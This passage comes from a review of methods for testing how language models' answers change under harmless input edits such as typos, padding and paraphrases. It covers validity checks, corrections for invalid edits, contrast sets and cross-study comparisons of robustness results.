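Morris and colleagues also want edited texts to be grammatical and to look unaltered. An invariance test doesn't always need either. A question full of typos looks wrong to anyone, but it is a fair test if people can still answer it.

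### People who answer the edited question

A more direct check is to give people the edited text and ask them for the answer. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) applies this check to classification by comparing the label people give an edited text with the original's label. If people are significantly less accurate on edited texts than on originals, a substantial share of the edits is probably invalid. The originals are needed as a baseline because people make mistakes on those too.

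*AdvExpander* (2020) reports a check of this kind on pairs of Quora questions. Three crowdworkers labelled each pair. Some pairs were original, some had been edited by TextFooler, which replaces words, and some had been edited by AdvExpander's own method, which adds words. The crowdworkers were about as accurate on AdvExpander's pairs as on the originals, but their accuracy fell to 71.5% on TextFooler's, mostly because of poor synonyms such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer".

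Even this result doesn't give the exact share of invalid edits. The workers chose between two labels, so they would guess right half the time on a pair that no longer made sense. If they made no other mistakes, a score of 71.5% could mean that 28.5% of the edits reversed the right label, or that 57% left the workers guessing. If they also made ordinary mistakes, both of those shares would be lower. This is less of a problem in reading comprehension, where a blind guess at a phrase in the passage is rarely right.

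Human answers suit invariance tests best because they directly measure whether an edit meets Jia and Liang's first requirement. They can also reveal problems that comparing the texts would miss. For example, a person checking a renamed passage may confirm that every name is in place without noticing that the question can no longer be answered. However, collecting human answers is expensive, and people's occasional mistakes make the scores imprecise. AddSent used crowdworkers both to correct and filter the added sentences and to answer the edited questions. A larger test can limit the cost by having people answer only a random sample.

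### Automatic judges

Automatic scores can cover every edit with little effort, but some are poor substitutes for human judgement. In *Elephant in the Room* (2020), an automatic score for meaning broadly agreed with people's views on whether edits had preserved the meaning. BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences from machine translation research, did less well, giving high scores to some edits that people considered bad paraphrases. A measure of shared wording can miss a change in meaning because changing one crucial word leaves nearly all the others in place.

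A language model can judge meaning more flexibly. Tran used Llama-3.3-70B to check the edits in perturber, IBM's open-source editing tool. The model judged three times whether the original and edited texts in each of 313 pairs had the same meaning. It labeled the meaning unchanged in every pair with layout changes, such as extra spaces, and in 74% of the pairs with word-level edits, which include typos, contractions and synonyms. As a control, Tran included edits meant to change the content, and the model labeled an average of 15% of those as having the same meaning.

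The control shows that the judge did not approve everything, and it gives a rough idea of how often the judge was wrong. If the judge approved all valid edits and 15% of invalid ones, an approval rate of 74% would mean that about 31% of the word-level edits were invalid (26% divided by 85%). The true share is probably lower, because the judge also rejected some valid edits. It often rejected texts with altered characters, such as digits in place of similar letters, although Tran expects a reader to get the same meaning from them.

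Tran also measured edit distance, which is how much the characters of a text changed. If a judge approved a pair only because the two texts were almost identical, the approval would be weak evidence that the tool can reword a text safely. On a scale where 0 means no change, the median distance ranged from 0.13 for character edits to 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the judge was comparing texts that really differed.

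Tran chose edit distance over a common automatic score for similarity of meaning because that score largely duplicated the judge's verdicts, with a correlation of 0.57. Edit distance had a weaker correlation with the verdicts, −0.37, which Tran describes as nearly independent, though it is still far from zero. A large edit distance shows only that the text changed, and the judge may still be wrong about how the change affected the meaning.

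One of the paper's examples suggests that the judge sometimes approved edits that changed a question's meaning. The original question is "What is the capital of France". The paper prints only the start of the rewritten version, "Why did the capital of France", and reports that the judge called the meaning the same. A question that starts this way asks for a reason, so "Paris" is very unlikely to be the answer. Tran presents this example as representative of its group of edits, not as a failure, because its edit distance was the median among the pairs the judge had approved.

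Tran asked the judge about meaning, but it might have done better if given the edited question and the expected answer and asked whether the answer was still correct. For example, "Paris" clearly doesn't answer a question about why the capital did something. The judge could also then approve near-equivalent texts and added sentences, which change the meaning but not the answer.

Tran acknowledges that the approval rates are only a rough guide to the tool's quality, because all the pairs came from six original texts. A larger test would also need people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts, since the judge may make some of the same mistakes as the models under test.

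The judge's approval is more convincing when the meaning is clear. Tran changed "of" to "off" in the science question "Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation?", and the judge considered the two versions equivalent. The edit makes the sentence ungrammatical, but no reader would answer differently because of it. The model changed its answer from wind to snow.

### Correcting a failure rate for invalid edits

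Some invalid edits will survive any affordable check, but simple arithmetic limits how much they can distort the result. Let r be the share of answers that change and e the share of edits that are invalid. If every invalid edit changed an answer, only r − e of the cases are failures on valid edits. If no invalid edit changed an answer, all the failures are on valid edits. Valid edits make up 1 − e of the cases, so their failure rate F satisfies

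max(0, (r − e) / (1 − e)) ≤ F ≤ min(1, r / (1 − e))

BERT-large changed 11.6% of its SQuAD answers when CheckList swapped letters in the questions. If, for illustration, 5% of those edits were invalid, 1,000 cases would include 116 changed answers and 950 valid edits. Between 66 and 116 of the changed answers would come from valid edits, depending on how many invalid edits also changed the answer, so the failure rate on valid edits would be between 6.9% and 12.2%.

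If the model reads reasonably well, the true rate is probably nearer the lower figure, because an invalid edit is a good reason to change an answer. For instance, if half of the invalid edits changed an answer, the rate would be 91 out of 950, or 9.6%.

The next table applies the formula to four results for typos. The Quora figures come from CheckList's letter swaps, and the last row is Delaunay's result with typos in 20% of the content words.

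| Model and task | Answers changed | Range if 2% of edits are invalid | Range if 5% of edits are invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, SQuAD | 11.6% | 9.8% to 11.8% | 6.9% to 12.2% |
| BERT-base, Quora pairs | 18.2% | 16.5% to 18.6% | 13.9% to 19.2% |
| RoBERTa-base, Quora pairs | 12.0% | 10.2% to 12.2% | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| Nimble-9B, e-SNLI | 5.0% | 3.1% to 5.1% | 0% to 5.3% |

Even if 5% of the edits to the Quora pairs were invalid, that could not explain why BERT-base changed more answers than RoBERTa-base, since the two models' ranges don't overlap. Nimble-9B's result is much less certain, because if 5% of the typos were invalid, they could account for every changed answer.

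These ranges do not include sampling error. With 500 test cases, a failure rate of 11.6% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, regardless of the quality of the edits.

To estimate e, the share of edits that are invalid, the tester should check a random sample of all the edits, preferably without seeing the model's answers. A small sample gives only a loose upper limit on e. If the tester finds no invalid edits among 100, e could still be as high as 3% (at 95% confidence).

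Reading the failures is a better use of time if the tester mainly wants to know how many are real errors. Cho and colleagues found that around 60% of the failures they read were real errors. If those failures were typical, their average failure rate of 18% would correspond to a real error rate of about 11%. Reading failures won't reveal invalid edits that left the answer unchanged, but these affect only the denominator of the error rate, which matters little when most edits are valid.

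### Edits that should change the answer

Invalid edits affect some models more than others. If 5% of the edits in an invariance test change the correct answer, a model that always answers correctly has a 5% failure rate, while a model that gives the same answer regardless of the text gets a perfect score.

To catch a model that ignores the text, a tester can use a contrast set, one of the related methods Tran lists. A contrast set consists of small edits that should change the answer. For example, if the original passage says that the engine ran before 1712, the edited passage says that it ran after 1712.

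Ribeiro and colleagues test two kinds of name change on pairs of Quora questions. Replacing a person's name in both questions shouldn't affect whether they ask the same thing, but BERT-base changed its prediction in 11.8% of those cases and RoBERTa-base in 9.4%. Replacing the name in only one question makes the two questions different, as in "What does India think of Donald Trump?" and "What India thinks about John Green". BERT-base failed this second test 35.1% of the time and RoBERTa-base 30.1%.

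The models may give names too much weight, as the first result suggests, but the second shows that they also often give them too little.

BERT-large showed a similar weakness in reading comprehension. One passage in CheckList reads "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor", and the question is "Who is not an actor?" BERT-large answered "Mark", which would have been right without the word "not". It failed every case of this type. A typo in "not" would probably have left BERT-large's answer unchanged, so the case would count as a pass in an invariance test.

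The two kinds of test are most informative when they use the same questions. If a model keeps its answer after a typo and changes it correctly after a contrasting edit, it probably used the relevant part of the text. Contrasting edits also need checking, because a new date or an added "not" may leave the answer to a particular question unchanged. The words that Delaunay's program protects from typos are good candidates for contrasting edits, since altering a negation is one of the surest ways to change an answer.

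## Which edits change the most answers

Failure rates from different studies are a poor basis for ranking edits, because one study's rate for typos and another's for name swaps usually come from different models, questions and scoring rules. Only a study that applies several edits to the same models and questions can show which edit changes more answers, and even then one edit may rank higher only because it was applied more heavily.

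### What a fair comparison needs

Typos in 50% of the words usually change more answers than typos in 10%, so a tester who compares two kinds of typo should damage the same share of words with each. Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, limited the number of edits in each text. This keeps the edits mild, but three typos damage a short question much more than a long passage. No rule determines how many typos are equivalent to an added sentence, so the best a tester can do when comparing the two is try each edit at several strengths.

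Comparing edits by how many answers they change also requires applying them to the same questions. Doubling the question mark flipped more of BiDAF's correct answers than contracting "what is" did, but nearly every question ends in a question mark, and far fewer contain a phrase that a program can contract.

Finally, the tester needs to compare answers question by question. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an edit makes 60 of those answers wrong and corrects 50 of the others. Accuracy falls only from 80% to 79%, although at least 110 answers changed.

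| | Correct after the edit | Wrong after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the edit | 740 | 60 |
| Wrong before the edit | 50 | 150 |

Accuracy fell from 80% to 79%, but 110 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Some of the 150 answers that were wrong both times may also have changed.

These paired counts also show how uncertain the one-point drop is. If the edit were equally likely to break and to repair an answer, the difference between the two counts would have a standard error of about √110, or 10.5 questions. A difference of 10 is therefore weak evidence that the edit lowers accuracy. With only the two accuracy figures, a tester would have to allow for a standard error of about 18 questions.

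Some of the 110 changes may come from random variation between runs. If 40 answers change between right and wrong when the tester repeats the original questions, the edit accounts for about 70 of the 110.

Net accuracy is least informative when a model is guessing. If a model picks at random among four options, and picks again after the edit, its accuracy stays at about 25%, but 37.5% of its answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right (2 × 0.25 × 0.75).

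Some tools score robustness only by the net change in performance. The testing library fmeval does this for every task except open-ended generation, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024). It would report the example above as a one-point loss and miss cases like the one Tran found, where about fifty answers changed but accuracy hardly moved.

### Average and worst case

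If each of five edits changes 5% of a model's correct answers, 95% stay the same under any one edit. The share that stays the same under all five, as a CheckList case with five versions requires, depends on whether the edits affect the same questions. It is 95% if all five change the same answers, 77.4% if their effects are independent, and 75% if each changes different answers.

Random variation also lowers a worst-case score, as it did for people on AddSent. If repeating an unedited question makes 1% of correct answers wrong, about 95% of them stay correct across five repeats.

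*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022) made worst-case scoring a standard part of testing language models. It takes a model's worst result across the versions of each question, then averages these results over all the questions. In nine question-answering tests, the models of 2022 typically lost 5 to 10 points on this score. They lost about as much on a separate fairness score, which covers changes to names, gendered words and dialect. The standard robustness score doesn't show which of its edits change the most answers, because HELM applies them all to the same text.

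The fairness edits reversed the ranking of two models on HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the most likely ending to a text. A model from Cohere fell from 81.1% to 66%, while TNLG v2 fell from 79.9% to 67.8%.

HELM also ran its tests with three different sets of worked examples in the prompt, leaving the questions unedited. For most models, the scores on a typical test varied by less than three points. But on Natural Questions with passages, the F1 of OpenAI's davinci model was 0.376, 0.611 or 0.636, depending on the examples, which is a larger difference than most edits cause.

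### Fifteen edits on eight models

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison that includes large commercial models. It applied 15 edits, one at a time, to six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA, and tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models. The table shows how many points of accuracy five of the models lost, averaged over the six tests. A negative number is a gain.

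| Edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 9.3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Very common words deleted | 4.6 | 8.3 | 5.1 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 9.4 |
| Words split in two | 1.9 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.2 | 3.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 21.6 |
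| Blank lines at both ends | −1.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.3 | 3.3 |
| A persona added to the prompt | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Grammar paraphrased | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −1.8 |
| *Accuracy with no edit* | *78.6%* | *74.0%* | *81.5%* | *66.4%* | *43.5%* |

Typos substantially hurt every model's performance, while the effect of quotation marks ranged from almost nothing to the largest loss in the table. Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions easier by standardizing their language.

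Each word had a 50% chance of receiving typos but only a 30% chance of being split, so part of the gap between those two rows comes from the difference in rates. The typo rate is also far above what Náplava and colleagues found in real writing, where 5% to 12% of words had errors.

GPT-5 lost at least 3.5 points under every edit that changed or added words or spaces within the prompt. One of these edits, adding spaces around punctuation, lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Adding characters at the two ends of the prompt hardly affected GPT-5's score. GPT-5 may be that sensitive, but similar losses under very different edits could also come from a difference in how the researchers ran the tests. They ran each version once, so there is no second run on the unedited prompts to help show which explanation is right.

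The typos, splits and deletions seem to have left most questions answerable. GPT-5, acting as judge, found that 5 of 2,400 edited questions had lost crucial information. People checked a smaller sample and agreed with the judge 94% of the time. Since the judge flagged so few edits, most of the disagreements were probably cases where people saw a problem, so the true share of invalid edits may be closer to 6% than to 0.2%. Invalid edits could therefore explain a noticeable part of the smaller losses.

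### What the headline percentages measure

Tran quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which the loss of accuracy was up to 12%. The figure in the current version is about 21%. The closest match in its results is for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 21.6 percentage points, about half of its original score, when the prompt had five quotation marks at each end (from 43.5% to 21.9%). The same edit lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 27.3 points when the prompt included worked examples.

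Some of this loss probably has little to do with understanding the question. Romanou and colleagues counted an answer only if the model put its letter in a required format. With worked examples and quotation marks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 10.7%, well below random guessing, apparently because the quotation marks often kept it from giving a usable answer. That is still a failure for someone who relies on the software, even if the model understood the question.

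The second headline figure is that a single edit changes the ranking of models in 63% of cases. The ranking covers six open models, and a change in the order of any of their 15 pairs counts, although Tran describes the figure as a reversal between two models. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B were only 1.7 points apart on average before any edit, so a small shift could reverse them. Without repeated runs on the unedited questions, nobody can tell how often the order would have changed anyway.

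An edit can lower accuracy more than another does but change the ranking of models less. Typos lowered the six open models' accuracy by 8.2 points on average, and blank lines lowered it by 2.4. But the rank correlation with the original order was 0.82 for typos and only 0.63 for blank lines, where 1 means an identical order. Typos lowered accuracy by similar amounts for all six models, while blank lines lowered Llama-3.1-70B's by 8.1 points and barely affected most of the others.

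The third figure is that edits account for up to half of the variance in performance. To calculate it, Romanou and colleagues score each answer Y as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and split the variance into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

If the model gets a share p of a question's versions right, the variance within that question is p(1 − p), which is zero when it gets every version right or every version wrong. The brittleness score is the fraction of the total variance that is within questions.

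Suppose a model always answers 70% of the questions correctly, always misses 10%, and gets the remaining 20% right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 80%, so the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The within-question part is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 31% of the total, which is the brittleness score. So if half of the variance is within questions, that doesn't mean half of the answers change.

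The score counts changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately, which net accuracy can't do. It still misses changes from one wrong answer to another, and it includes any random variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues also point out that harsher edits would raise the score, so it can't be compared with scores from a different set of edits.

On MMLU and GPQA, edits accounted for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning many models are now similarly competent at these tests. That explanation is plausible for MMLU, but GPQA is hard for the smaller open models, which may have changed their answers so often because they were guessing.

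### Strength and dataset

*LANTERN* allows a cleaner comparison of three kinds of spelling error, because it applies each to the same share of words. It covers twelve open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in points, calculated from each model's published scores. MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about short stories, is the only one of the four tests with errors added to the passage.

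| Test and share of words damaged | Wrong letter typed | Letter removed | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 10% | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| MMLU, 30% | 3.9 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| MMLU, 50% | 6.1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, 50% (ten models) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| MuSR, 50% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| GPQA, 50% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

On MMLU, wrong letters did the most harm and doubled letters the least at all three rates. With 50% of the words damaged, doubled letters were the mildest error for all twelve models, and wrong letters were worse than missing ones for eleven of them. Doubling may do less harm because it keeps every original letter of the word. But doubling letters in 50% of the words did more harm than typing wrong letters in 10% of them, so a study that compared only those two settings would have ranked the two errors in the opposite order.

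The order was the same on MMLU-Pro and MuSR but not on GPQA. Before any edit, most of the models scored between 24% and 35% on GPQA, close to the 25% that guessing would give.

The MMLU-Pro row leaves out two versions of Gemma-2-2B. They scored 7.4% and 9.4% on clean questions, about what random guessing would give on a test with up to ten options, but 22.2% and 28.9% when 10% of the words had wrong letters. The increase is much more likely to come from a problem in the clean run, though *LANTERN* treats it as a sign of robustness. Repeating that run would have been an easy way to check.

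Editing the answer options lowered accuracy far more than misspelling the question did. When "All of the above" replaced a wrong option on MMLU, the twelve models lost 13.6 points on average, although the right answer was still there. Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" raised accuracy by 2.7 points, perhaps because the models found it easy to rule out. *LANTERN* reports its largest losses when "None of these" replaced the right option, but that edit changes the correct answer, so it doesn't belong in an invariance test.

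### Orderings that recur

The next table brings together comparisons in which one study applied several edits to the same models and the same dataset.

| Study | Edits and where they go | Models | Measure | Result, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckList, SQuAD | Letter swap in the question; random sentence in the passage | BERT-large | Answers changed | 11.6%; 9.8% |
| CheckList, Quora | Letter swap; the same new name in both questions | BERT-base | Predictions changed | 18.2%; 11.8% |
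| NoiseQA | Speech recognition errors; nearby-key typos; translation errors, all in the question | BERT | Loss of F1 | 17.6; 11.1; 4.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues, BoolQ | Nearby-key typos; letter swaps, in the question and passage | Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | Loss of accuracy | 9.2; 7.2 |
| *LANTERN*, MMLU | Wrong, missing or doubled letters in half of the question's words | Twelve small open models | Loss of accuracy | 6.1; 5.4; 2.7 |
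| Romanou and colleagues | Typos; split words; paraphrased grammar, all in the question | Eight models | Loss of accuracy, lowest to highest | 4.3 to 9.3; 0.5 to 6.3; −2.4 to 5.7 |
| *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* | One mixture of case, contractions, spelling and spacing | Models of 2022 | Loss on worst-case score | Mostly 5 to 10 |

Typing a wrong letter usually does more harm than other spelling errors. It was worse than swapping letters in Zhu and colleagues' tests on BoolQ, and worse than removing or doubling letters on three of *LANTERN*'s four tests. Typos also hurt all eight models that Romanou and colleagues tested more than paraphrases did. Those typos were heavy and the paraphrases were good, so the result may not hold for lighter typos or worse paraphrases.

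The evidence on name swaps is older and weaker. On Quora question pairs, typos made by swapping letters changed more predictions than replacing names did, for both BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. But names can be replaced only in pairs that contain them, so the two tests used different questions.

Neither typos nor irrelevant sentences can be said to do more harm in general. CheckList's rates for the two on SQuAD are too close to rank them, and the order could depend on how many typos are added or whether the irrelevant sentence almost answers the question. None of the studies in the table gives a separate rate for contractions, so their rank is unknown.

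The effect of padding, or characters added to the ends of a prompt, depends most on the model. Adding quotation marks was the most harmful of the fifteen edits for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but one of the mildest for GPT-5. The type of question also matters. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, which require a written answer, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 44.6 points, while word-level edits lowered it by 14.9 points. On the multiple-choice tests, typos hurt the same model more than any kind of padding.

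Combining edits can lower accuracy more than either edit alone. When Romanou and colleagues applied edits to MMLU in pairs, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45 points. The result also depended on which edit came first.

### Size and reasoning

Larger models lost somewhat less accuracy to typos in Romanou and colleagues' main tests. Qwen3-4B lost 12% of its original accuracy, Qwen3-8B lost 11% and Qwen3-32B lost 9%. Llama-3.1-8B lost 21% and Llama-3.1-70B lost 11%. But when the prompt included worked examples, typos lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 18.3 points, about twice the drop for the two smaller Qwen models. The advantage of larger models may therefore depend on the prompt.

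*LANTERN* finds no clear link between size and robustness, partly because it compares losses in points. A weak model has fewer correct answers to lose, and about 25% of MMLU answers would be right by guessing. A fairer measure is the share of the accuracy above guessing that the model loses:

(a − a′) / (a − 0.25)

When half of the words had wrong letters, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 5.5 points of accuracy and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 lost 6.8. By the adjusted measure, the small Llama lost 26%, the instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 17%, and Phi-4 lost 13%. Size isn't the only factor, since the instruction-trained Gemma-7B lost a larger share than the newer Gemma-2-2B.

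The brittleness scores are closer to a count of answer flips than any of these losses are. Edits accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and somewhat more than a quarter in Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which suggests that the commercial models' answers were more stable. Neither commercial model is the latest from its developer.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without it, using typos, deleted common words and extra spaces. Without reasoning, the edits lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, from 92.0% to 89.2%. With reasoning, they lowered it by 2.4 points, from 93.0% to 90.6%. The 0.4-point difference is statistically significant because the test was so large, but few users would notice it.

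Across 83,870 questions, reasoning corrected 3,413 answers that were wrong without it, but it also made 1,454 right answers wrong. GPT-5, which scored the quality of the reasoning, rated it slightly lower when the questions were edited. Romanou and colleagues conclude that reasoning protects a model mainly when the edit leaves the reasoning intact. The benefit may not extend to other models, since in Zhu and colleagues' smaller tests, typos hurt GPT-5.4's performance more with reasoning than without it.
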